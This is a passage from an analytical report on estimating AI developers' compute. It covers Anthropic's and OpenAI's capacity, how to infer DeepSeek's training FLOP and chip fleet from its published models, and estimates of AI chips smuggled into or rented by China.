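None of this confirms the full 1.4 gigawatts, because more than half of that capacity would have to be outside Indiana. Estimates for a single campus can also differ. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI expected the Indiana campus to be the first in the world to reach 1 gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

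### Models served through partners' clouds

When cloud companies offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers, it is debatable whose compute this uses. Until the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, Microsoft gave OpenAI 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models, and OpenAI did not pay for the chips. Since then, OpenAI has received none of that revenue. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of its OpenAI estimate, but thinks including it could add about 25%, raising the figure for the end of 2025 to roughly 2.2 million H100e.

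Anthropic, by contrast, pays for the chips its partners use to run its models, counts all the revenue as its own and then pays the partners a share. Its cloud bill therefore probably already includes this compute, so adding an allowance for it would count the chips twice.

Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's sales through partners from the partners' share of the revenue, reportedly $360 million in 2025. If partners receive 20–40% of the revenue they bring in, total sales were between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI uses roughly $1 billion, a little over a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. It concludes that models served through partners used only about 10% of Anthropic's compute, because most of the compute went to research and training. That seems to have been true in early 2026 too. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that serving customers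 accounted for less than a third of the company's compute bill in the first half of the year.

A fair comparison should treat the compute that partners use to serve a company's models the same way for both companies. Epoch AI's main estimates put Anthropic at 68% of OpenAI's compute, but the figure falls to about 62% if this compute is excluded for both and to about 55% if it is included for both. An assessor estimating how large a model each company could train should exclude it, because a developer may not be able to move those chips to research. An assessor measuring how much compute each company's models use worldwide should include it.

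### Anthropic's growth in 2026

Anthropic's spending has risen so fast that estimates for the end of 2025 are already out of date. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and Sacra reports another $9.863 billion for the third quarter.

Converting the third-quarter bill to H100e requires at least two prices, because Anthropic attributed $5 billion of it to short-term compute at higher cost. As an example of a higher price, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for chips that Epoch AI puts at about 280,000 H100e, or $4.50 per H100e-hour. At that price, Anthropic's $5 billion would have paid for about 500,000 H100e during the quarter. The other $4.9 billion would have paid for 1.4 million H100e at OpenAI's 2025 price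 of $1.60, or 2.1 million at the $1.03 that Anthropic may have paid. The total is roughly 1.9 to 2.6 million H100e, compared with 4.3 million if the whole bill is converted at $1.03.

Some of this capacity may not last. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes two agreements with SpaceX that will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can end the first on 90 days' notice from January 2027 and the second from March.

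Wallstreetcn reports that Anthropic has told investors it plans to have about 5 gigawatts available by the end of 2026 and about twice that a year later. If the new capacity is as efficient as what OpenAI added in 2025, 5 gigawatts would provide about 4.9 million H100e. That is around twice the estimate from the third-quarter bill, so Anthropic would need to bring a lot of capacity online in the last months of the year. Newer chips could raise the H100e figure, while delays at a few large sites could lower it.

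Signed contracts give much larger totals, but for later years. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed agreements for 14.8 gigawatts in 11 months. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) says the company passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) specifies that this capacity was contracted. Announced projects can also fall through. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* lists a rejected expansion in Texas, a paused project in Britain and an abandoned site in Norway.

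Equipment orders are firmer evidence of future capacity, because the buyer has committed money to a particular machine. *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a deal in which Anthropic took over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of generators. But these would power whole sites, and some may be spares. If a fifth are spares and the PUE is 1.2, the generators could supply about 1.1 gigawatts of IT power once installed.

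## Working back from a published model to the compute behind it

DeepSeek builds all its own clusters, according to a newspaper's summary of a leaked record of Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors in May 2026 (李 and 温, 2026, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*). An assessor therefore can't work out its chip count from a cloud bill. But DeepSeek publishes the size of its models and the amount of text it trains them on, and an assessor can use these two figures to estimate how much computation the training took.

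### The rule and the hardware check

The usual rule is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, process the token, and about four more work out how to adjust the parameters. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for any one token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a small part of the network. The rule leaves out the arithmetic of comparing tokens with one another, so it underestimates the compute for training on very long texts.

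The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using the total number of parameters by mistake would give a figure 18 times too high.

The assessor can then check this against the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

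DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic power but slower connections between chips. The H800's 16-bit peak is about 989 trillion operations per second, so the chips could have done at most 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. The run needed 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about 33%.

That utilisation is believable for a large training run. At 100% utilisation, the run would have taken about 920,000 chip-hours, so a reported number close to that would have clearly indicated underreporting. If DeepSeek had hidden two-thirds of its chip-hours, its real utilisation would have been only 11%, which is hard to reconcile with the detailed engineering it published. The check can't rule out a smaller understatement. If the run actually took 1.5 times the reported hours, utilisation would be 22%, which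 is low but possible.

Epoch AI did the same check in early 2025 and got a utilisation of 23%, because it used the 8-bit peak of a slower version of the H800. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit, so either peak is defensible, but utilisation figures are comparable only if they use the same one. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its costs. It was instead puzzled that the run had been so expensive, and suggested that mixtures of experts are hard to train efficiently because the chips have to exchange so much data.

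V3's parameter count is easier to verify than its training token count, which only DeepSeek can check. Anyone can download the model and count its parameters, as Epoch AI did from the configuration file. Epoch AI considers 14.8 trillion training tokens reasonable for a model of this size.

### What $5.576 million pays for

DeepSeek priced the 2.788 million GPU hours at an assumed rent of $2 each, which gives $5.576 million. Nearly all of it, $5.328 million, was for pre-training, the main training stage. Teaching the model to handle longer texts cost another $238,000, and post-training cost $10,000.

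The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report states that its total excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, which test a design by changing or removing one part of it. It also reports that the main run never had to return to an earlier saved version, so any failed attempts would belong to the excluded research. The figure is chip-hours multiplied by rent, so it also omits salaries and most of the price of the chips. At Epoch AI's central price of $28,200 for a Hopper chip, the 2,048 chips in V3's cluster would have cost about $58 million, ten times the cost of the run.

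DeepSeek trained V3 to imitate the reasoning of a model from its R1 series, and the post-training figure of 5,000 chip-hours is probably far too small to include training that model as well.

A few weeks after V3's release, SemiAnalysis published a much larger figure in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). The firm believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, which it shared with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund it grew out of. SemiAnalysis estimated spending of about $1.6 billion on the servers and $944 million on operating them.

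| | DeepSeek's figure | SemiAnalysis's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $5.576 million | $1.6 billion |
| Covers | Chip time for one model's final training | Servers for training, research, inference and trading |
| Chips | 2,048 H800s for about two months | About 50,000 Hopper chips of several types |
| Price used | Assumed rent | Purchase |

The $5.576 million and $1.6 billion figures could both be right. The first is an estimate of what another company would pay to repeat the V3 run if it already knew exactly what to do. The second is an estimate of what it would cost to assemble the equipment behind DeepSeek and High-Flyer. The V3 run used about 0.6% of the hours that 50,000 chips provide in a year, so its size is very weak evidence of how many other chips there were. Commentators were wrong to treat $5.576 million as the cost of building DeepSeek, but the $1.6 billion estimate doesn't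 show that DeepSeek lied about V3.

### The evidence for 50,000 chips

Patel and colleagues gave types for only part of DeepSeek's estimated 50,000 GPUs: about 10,000 H800s, about 10,000 H100s and orders for many more H20s. If the other 30,000 were all H20s, which count as 0.15 H100e each, the fleet came to about 24,500 H100e. Patel and colleagues warned against reading the estimate as 50,000 H100s, which would roughly double the figure for DeepSeek's computing power.

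Their evidence in the article is thin. High-Flyer's purchase of 10,000 older A100 chips in 2021 shows that the group bought on a large scale before export controls, but not what it bought later. DeepSeek boasted in job adverts of access to tens of thousands of GPUs, but it was trying to attract recruits, and those GPUs could include the A100s. For the Hopper chips, Patel and colleagues wrote "we believe" and referred readers to SemiAnalysis's model of chip shipments, which it sells to customers. The firm follows the chip trade closely, so its belief deserves some weight, but other analysts can't check it without seeing the model.

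The $1.6 billion figure is at least possible. At $28,200 for each H800 or H100 and $12,500 for each H20, the chips would cost about $940 million. The other $660 million would have to cover the rest of the servers, and perhaps the A100s too.

Patel and colleagues also argued that DeepSeek left the compute for R1, its reasoning model, out of the R1 paper because the figure would reveal a larger fleet of chips. Epoch AI's estimates weaken that argument. It estimates that R1's additional training cost about $1 million and that the 2,048 chips used for V3 could have done the main part in seven or eight days. Generating R1's fine-tuning data needn't have taken a large fleet either, because the final set held about 6.4 billion tokens, 0.3% of the roughly 2 trillion the model produced during the main part of training.

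### DeepSeek's fleet in 2026

The leaked record of the investor meeting gives a much lower figure: the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months, as Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Neither DeepSeek nor Liang had confirmed the record, but 李 and 温 write that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for the record. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) takes the same number from the same document, so it adds no independent support.

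If most of the 20,000 had just arrived, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 before that, well under half of what SemiAnalysis's estimate implies for January 2025. High-Flyer may have kept many of the shared chips, some of the H20 orders may not have arrived before sales stopped in April 2025, or SemiAnalysis may have been wrong. Liang was also raising money, which gave him a reason to stress the company's shortage of chips. "H-series" is vague too, since it could include H20s.

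Liang's figure is probably the better guide to what DeepSeek itself could use in early 2026, because he was in a position to know and investors could ask for proof. SemiAnalysis's figure may still be roughly right for DeepSeek and High-Flyer together a year earlier.

His claim that DeepSeek gets comparable results with a twentieth of American companies' compute can't be about total compute. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic had about 60 times the compute of 20,000 H100 equivalents, and OpenAI 87 times. He may have meant the compute used to train a single model.

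DeepSeek's V4 models don't settle the question of its fleet. *DeepSeek-V4* describes V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, and V4-Flash, with 13 billion and 32 trillion:

V4-Pro: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

V4-Flash: 6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion = 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At V3's rate of FLOP per chip-hour, the two together would take about 9.9 million H800-hours, which would cost $20 million at $2 an hour. A cluster of 5,000 H800s could do that in under three months, so DeepSeek had more than enough chips by either Liang's or SemiAnalysis's figure. The true number of hours was probably somewhat higher, because DeepSeek's researchers reported unstable training and had to go back to earlier saved versions, which hadn't happened with V3.

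DeepSeek's next fleet of chips may be mostly Chinese. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), citing people familiar with the plan, reports that the company intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips. If each has half the arithmetic power of an H100, 160,000 of them would add 80,000 H100e, four times the fleet Liang described. Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) reports that DeepSeek intends to train its next major model on Huawei's chips, after using them only for inference. SemiAnalysis has also changed its emphasis, and Shan and Patel's *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (October 2026) describes DeepSeek as unable to buy the compute it needs.

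### From one run to a fleet

To get from a model to a fleet, an assessor has to know what else the chips were doing:

fleet = chip-hours of the year's final runs ÷ share of chip time spent on final runs ÷ hours each chip works in a year

A final run is the one that produces the model a company releases. Assuming chips are busy 80% of the time, each runs for about 7,000 hours a year. If V3 had been DeepSeek's only final run in a year and had taken 10% of the company's chip time, the fleet would have been about 4,000 chips. At 2%, it would have been about 20,000. V3's FLOP count is probably accurate to within a few tens of per cent, but the assumed share of chip time alone can change the fleet estimate fivefold.

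Final training runs seem to use a small share of a company's compute, judging by the few companies with usable data. Epoch AI concluded from press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final runs or inference. It later found that final runs were a small part of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final runs, even though companies behind the leaders might be expected to copy what works and skip the experiments.

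These are shares of spending, which differ from shares of FLOP because chips are idle more of the time during experiments. If final runs take 10% of spending and experiments run at half the utilisation, final runs account for about 18% of the FLOP. An assessor should use the spending share when starting from chip-hours and the FLOP share when starting from FLOP.

DeepSeek may spend less of its compute on experiments than other companies do. In Momentum Works' translation of the leaked record, Liang says that exploratory research, meaning open-ended work on new methods, needs mainly ideas and very few chips. But testing a new design at a useful size takes many more chips, and he didn't say how DeepSeek divides its compute overall.

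ChinaTalk used V3 to estimate how many chips all of China needs for training. It multiplied V3's reported hours by 1.5, because it suspected that Chinese laboratories understate their compute, and added compute for experiments, failed runs and other developers' models. The total was about 298 million H100e-hours a year. ChinaTalk assumed that training clusters work four months a year at 80% utilisation, or 2,336 hours per chip, which gives about 128,000 H100e.

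Neither assumption is well supported. The hardware check allows for a factor of 1.5 but provides no evidence for it. The assumption that the clusters work only four months a year matters more, because a laboratory that runs experiments between final training runs keeps its chips busy. If the clusters worked all year, about 43,000 H100e would be enough.

ChinaTalk then added inference, which brought its minimum for the whole country to 558,000 H100e. It divided this by 20%, its guess at the share of China's chips that are working at any moment, and got 2.8 million, which almost exactly matches its separate count of chips. The match is weak confirmation, because a guess of 10% would have given 5.6 million and a guess of 30% would have given 1.9 million.

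### Reinforcement learning after the main training

The simple rule worked well for V3 because pre-training took 96% of the chip-hours. It works less well for reasoning models, which are also trained with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The published token count leaves out the text the model writes in these attempts.

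Epoch AI estimated this stage for R1 step by step. DeepSeek's charts showed about 8,000 training steps and answers averaging 4,000 tokens. The R1 paper didn't give the number of questions per step or answers per question, so Epoch AI took 1,024 and 64 from DeepSeek's earlier work. That makes about 2.1 trillion tokens:

2.1 trillion tokens × 37 billion parameters × 8 = about 6 × 10²³ FLOP

The multiplier is 8 instead of 6 because V3's design makes long answers unusually compute-intensive to generate. The result is just under a fifth of V3's pre-training compute. If DeepSeek used 512 questions per step, the true figure would be half as large, and a second round of reinforcement learning could have doubled it.

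A FLOP count also understates the chip time, because chips usually work less efficiently when a model is generating text than when it is reading training text. Epoch AI calculated that R1's reinforcement learning would have cost as much as pre-training if the chips had run at about 5% utilisation, which it considered unrealistically low.

Compute is harder to estimate for newer models. For V4, DeepSeek trained specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, used reinforcement learning on each, and then taught a single model to imitate them all. The final model's parameters and tokens don't show how much compute the specialists took. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes progressively increasing the data, tasks and attempts used in reinforcement learning. The rule therefore gives only a minimum for these models.

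V4.1-Flash also has two active parameter counts: 8 billion when reading a prompt and 16 billion when writing. With 45 trillion tokens, the rule gives 2.2 × 10²⁴ or 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The higher figure is probably closer, because a model in pre-training normally has to predict each token as if it were writing it.

### When a company publishes neither number

Most leading American companies publish neither parameter counts nor token counts, but the hardware formula still works if the size of the cluster and the length of the run are known. Liang told investors that the largest models have about 800 billion active parameters and that training one would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, not counting research. If a GB300, like a GB200, is equivalent to about 2.5 H100e, 50,000 of them running for 90 days at V3's 33% utilisation would do 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is enough to train an 800-billion-parameter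 model on 67 trillion tokens, about twice as many as DeepSeek used for V4. Liang's two numbers are therefore consistent with each other, but both are a competitor's guesses.

A company's spending can provide an upper bound on the compute used to train a model. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025. At $1.60 per H100e-hour and 33% utilisation, that would pay for about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. No single model trained that year could have used more, unless Anthropic paid much less for its chips or used them much more efficiently. If we assume the largest run took a tenth of the money, it used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

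Benchmark results are a poor substitute for either method. Epoch AI notes that Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, took about twice as much compute as V3 and did significantly worse. DeepSeek's researchers found that before post-training, V4.1-Flash was comparable to V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding, although its estimated compute under the rule is less than half as much. An assessor who judged compute by performance would have ranked the first pair in the wrong order and missed the difference in the second.

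Prices are no better a guide to size. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, while DeepSeek charged about $2.20 for R1, a model of similar ability. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's profit margin accounted for most of that 27-fold gap.

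## Estimating compute obtained through smuggling or rented abroad

An assessor can check DeepSeek's training runs because DeepSeek publishes its token counts. Nobody publishes such figures for chips smuggled into China, since smugglers want to avoid prosecution, and companies rarely publish them for chips that Chinese developers rent abroad. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) described these rentals as legal, but publicity could still lead Washington to restrict them, as it did in November 2026. Because outsiders see so little of any one company's supply, most published estimates cover China as a whole.

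### Counting the supply

In spring 2026, ChinaTalk counted four sources of chips separately and added them up:

| Source | H100e (median) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' accounts |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Court cases, press reports, simulation |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Chipmakers' reports |
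| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Reported clusters, simulation |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

Measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), Nvidia's H20 makes up nearly half of the legal imports and the H800 another quarter. Huawei accounts for 78% of the chips made in China. The range for Chinese-made chips is wide mainly because their actual computing power is uncertain.

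Smuggled and rented chips make up just over half of the total. If the errors in the four rows are independent, these two rows account for about nine-tenths of the uncertainty, so better data on Huawei's output would hardly narrow the range.

The smuggling row also contains two technical mistakes. For 2024, ChinaTalk took an estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips from CNAS (2025), an American think tank, and treated each chip as one H100e. But CNAS's model included many older A100s, and Epoch AI converts the estimate to about 103,000 H100e. Using Epoch AI's figure would lower the row from 452,000 to about 415,000. The interval is also too wide, because ChinaTalk added up the low ends for 2024 and 2025 and did the same with the high ends.

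ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China comes to about 1.8 million H100e, excluding rented chips, or 9% of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a share of about 10% since 2022, based on customs records and Chinese production. The Epoch figure dates from October 2026 and may cover a later period, but it supports the rough size of ChinaTalk's count.

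The other figure comes from a reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article. The comment cites a speech in which a Chinese government official said the country had 1.59 million petaFLOP/s of AI compute at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million, but only about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit operations.

### Counting the demand

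ChinaTalk's demand-based estimate combines a training estimate, based on DeepSeek-V3, with a larger one for inference. It estimates that inference, or running models for users, takes 237,000 H100e running continuously. Business customers need about 50,000 of these, based on a guess that Chinese business demand is 40% of American demand. Surveillance, military-related and industrial uses need another 45,000, the figure ChinaTalk is least confident in. Some 300 million casual users need only about 1,000.

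ChinaTalk then assumed that inference chips are busy 55% of the time, which raises the 237,000 to 431,000. It added the 128,000 for training to get 558,000, then divided by 20% to reach 2.8 million. The match with the supply count therefore depends on the 20%, which is a guess.

The calculation also seems to count idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all the chips China has bought that are doing anything at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips waiting for the next run. An average of about 271,000 H100e are working, with 237,000 for inference and 34,000 for training (298 million H100e-hours ÷ 8,760). Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives 1.4 million, half the published 2.8 million. A total of 2.8 million would mean that only about 10% of the chips were working.

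The two counts also may not cover the same chips. The supply count includes about a million H100e rented abroad, while the demand count is a multiple of the number of chips China has purchased. If the demand count excludes rented chips, it should be compared with the 1.8 million inside China. ChinaTalk's method gives that number at 31% utilisation, just above the 10–30% it considers plausible. Some of the workloads also run abroad, so they need no chips in China.

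Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports that Chinese laboratories told visitors compute shortages are holding them back, which is hard to reconcile with a fleet that is 80% idle. Both could be true if the idle chips belong to other organisations, are too weak for training or are still awaiting installation. But a shortage is some reason to doubt the lowest utilisation figures, and therefore the highest estimates of the fleet. The supply count is a better guide to the fleet's size than the demand count, which adds very little support to it.

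### From known smuggling cases to a total

The most detailed smuggling estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. One starts with reported cases of chips leaving legal supply chains:

smuggled compute = compute in known cases × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

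The known cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI converts to 141,000 H100e. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 come to about 111,000 H100e.

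Neither figure shows how many chips reached China. Prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million worth of the Supermicro servers arrived there, but also that most of the front company's orders went to China. Epoch AI's model uses $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for Supermicro and zero to 50,000 chips for Megaspeed. The Megaspeed case remains unsettled, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats were still seeking records in November.

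The middle of each range gives about 106,000 H100e for Supermicro and 55,000 for Megaspeed. With another 30,000 from the smaller cases, that makes 191,000. Epoch AI also assumes that reporting is about 80% accurate, which leaves 153,000. The detection rate then decides the result:

| Share of smuggling detected | Estimated total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
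| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation of this method has a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, almost the same spread as the table. The detection rate alone can therefore account for nearly all of the uncertainty. The report gives two different 90% intervals for the detection rate, 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a footnote.

Epoch AI bases its median detection rate of 25% on estimates for other crimes, which are about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects higher detection than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. A 25% rate means that three times as much smuggling went undetected as was detected. Since two schemes dominate the known cases, there would have to be about six more undetected schemes of similar size, or a very large number of small ones. Large schemes are probably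 easier to find, so the true rate by volume may be higher than 25%. But investigators often uncover a scheme years later, which lowers the rate for recent shipments.

### What vendors sell

The other method starts with the black market inside China, where vendors need to advertise and journalists can find them:

smuggled chips = number of vendors × chips sold per vendor ÷ share of chips sold through vendors

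Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 smuggled chips. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, while companies arrange the rest themselves. The geometric midpoints of the two ranges are 75 vendors and about 1,565 chips each, or 118,000 chips in total. Dividing by 82% to include the chips that companies arrange themselves gives 144,000. Sales per vendor are the weakest input, because the upper end of the range is nearly 60 times the lower end. Reporters counted vendors but mostly had to rely on the vendors' own sales claims, which a vendor looking for customers may exaggerate.

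This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e for both years, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averages random draws from the two methods, giving more weight to the diversion cases. The combined median is still closer to the vendor result, because a few very large draws pull the averages up. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent. But five cases appear in both sets of evidence, and some of the chips that reporters saw on sale may have come from the Supermicro scheme. An interval of roughly 200,000 to 2 million would be more cautious.

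### How the smuggling estimates compare

| | Chips, 2024 | H100e, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100e, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | – | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

For 2025, Epoch AI's H100e estimate is 54% higher than ChinaTalk's. Epoch AI counts 30% more chips, and its average chip is worth 19% more H100e because it assumes that about half were Nvidia's newer Blackwells. The press reports and the Supermicro case both involve many Blackwells, so Epoch AI's mix of chips looks more realistic.

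The intervals overlap widely, but the three estimates are not independent. Epoch AI took its 2024 vendor numbers from CNAS, and ChinaTalk started from CNAS's total. If CNAS misjudged the 2024 market, the error affects all three estimates.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the Supermicro case's price of about $17,700 per H100e, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for roughly 180,000 H100e. Some of the gap may be ordinary servers or paperwork errors, and some probably overlaps with the known cases. But the gap makes a total far below 200,000 H100e less likely, since Malaysia is only one route.

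Searching for individual transactions gives a much smaller number. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, found 56 restricted chips in six months of Chinese university and research purchases. It also found 50 diverted shipments, worth $13.4 million, in trade records from 2023 to 2025. At the same price, those shipments come to about 760 H100e, around 0.1% of Epoch AI's total. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents and thinks its findings almost certainly understate the trade. Such records can prove that a buyer obtained restricted chips, but they are almost no help in estimating the national total.

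An assessor who adds a newly discovered smuggling case should also reconsider the detection rate. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on tracking chips, describes the October 2026 arrest of a California server seller whom prosecutors accuse of sending more than $300 million of servers to China. That might be 17,000 H100e, though the servers included gaming cards, which convert differently. Adding the case to Epoch AI's list and still dividing by a 25% detection rate would raise the estimated total by up to 68,000 H100e. But discovering an old scheme does not add to the chips in China. It may mean that there was more smuggling than expected, or that investigators find a larger share of it.

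### Chips rented abroad

ChinaTalk estimated rented compute by listing data centres that Chinese companies reportedly use abroad, giving each a range of sizes, and multiplying the total to account for unreported rentals. The multiplier works like a detection rate, and the evidence for it is just as weak. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese customers, and none would say.

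*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100e and an upper bound of 9 million for the amount China rents. For the upper bound, King starts with the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies with no cloud business leaves about 16 million, and also removing what leading American laboratories use leaves about 11 million. After a closer look at smaller buyers, King concludes that about 9 million were available to rent.

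The 9 million figure is an upper limit that Chinese customers could have reached only by renting every available chip in the world. King thinks the truth is probably near 670,000, the amount that public reports support, but that would mean reporters had found nearly all the rentals. ChinaTalk's median is about 50% higher because it allows for unreported rentals, which seems more reasonable for a market where neither side discloses its contracts. ChinaTalk's interval of 600,000 to 1.8 million is the better one to use, though its low end implies that some of the reported capacity doesn't exist or serves other customers.

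The US government has not published a figure either. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau did not begin listing the countries where Chinese companies rent chips until August 2026, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the bureau did not say how much computing was involved when it announced its new rule on remote access in November.

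Satellite images can show a data center's capacity but rarely who rents it. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that one campus in Johor, Malaysia, grew from 282,000 H100e in January 2026 to 584,000 in October. The October figure is more than half of ChinaTalk's estimate for all rented compute, but Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown. Because the campus grew so fast, a count from the spring was out of date by autumn.

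Cloud companies can make it hard to separate rented chips from smuggled ones. If Megaspeed rents its remaining 86,000 chips to Chinese customers, those belong in the rented total, and the missing 50,000 belong in the smuggled total if they reached China. Counting all 136,000 as rented would then count the smuggled chips twice.

Chinese companies can probably use chips rented abroad for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but the chips in a training run exchange data mostly with each other, inside the data centre, so their distance from the engineers matters little. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centres in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. Rented chips may therefore be more useful to a developer than their H100e count suggests, since many are Blackwells, while much of the compute in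 China consists of H20s and Huawei chips.

### Bringing the count down to companies

Few reports of a rental give a number of chips. Each Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.53 H100e, so the reported deals convert as follows:

| Company | Reported capacity abroad | H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Part of 15,000 Blackwells from Datasection, a Japanese provider | Up to 38,000 | Under contract |
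| ByteDance | About 36,000 B200s with Aolani Cloud in Malaysia | 91,000 | Mostly planned |
| ByteDance | Oracle's data centres in Johor | No published count | In use |
| Alibaba | Data centres in Southeast Asia | No published count | In use |
| INF Tech | About 2,300 Blackwells in Indonesia | 5,800 | In use |

Tan describes Tencent's deal as $1.2 billion for 15,000 B200s, but the *Financial Times* report behind this, as quoted in Wccftech's *China Tencent gains access to Nvidia Blackwell AI chips*, says the customer had access to "a significant portion" of Datasection's 15,000 chips. The estimate of 38,000 H100e is therefore a maximum. Some of the chips may be the newer B300s. Lee and Chen's *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster* describes an order of 10,000 B300s for a large, unnamed cloud company at a site in Sydney. The difference hardly affects the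 conversion, because the two chips have similar 8-bit arithmetic power.

The $1.2 billion price is a rough check on the figure of 15,000 chips. At $3.30 per chip-hour, the rent SemiAnalysis reported for a similar Blackwell in 2025, 15,000 chips cost about $434 million a year, so $1.2 billion would rent them for 2.8 years. A three-year contract would therefore cover almost all 15,000 chips, but a five-year contract would cover only about 8,300, or 21,000 H100e. Tan writes that many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia sign for five to seven years.

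Tencent's budget suggests it planned to use much more. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) cites a source saying Tencent had intended to spend at least 30 billion yuan, a little over $4 billion, on Nvidia chips in 2027. If Tencent spent all of it on rent at $1.30 to $4.50 per H100e-hour, it could rent roughly 100,000 to 350,000 H100e for a year. Alibaba planned to spend even more overseas. All three companies are now moving part of these budgets to Chinese chips because of the new US rule, so the plans show how much compute they wanted but are weaker evidence of how much they will have.

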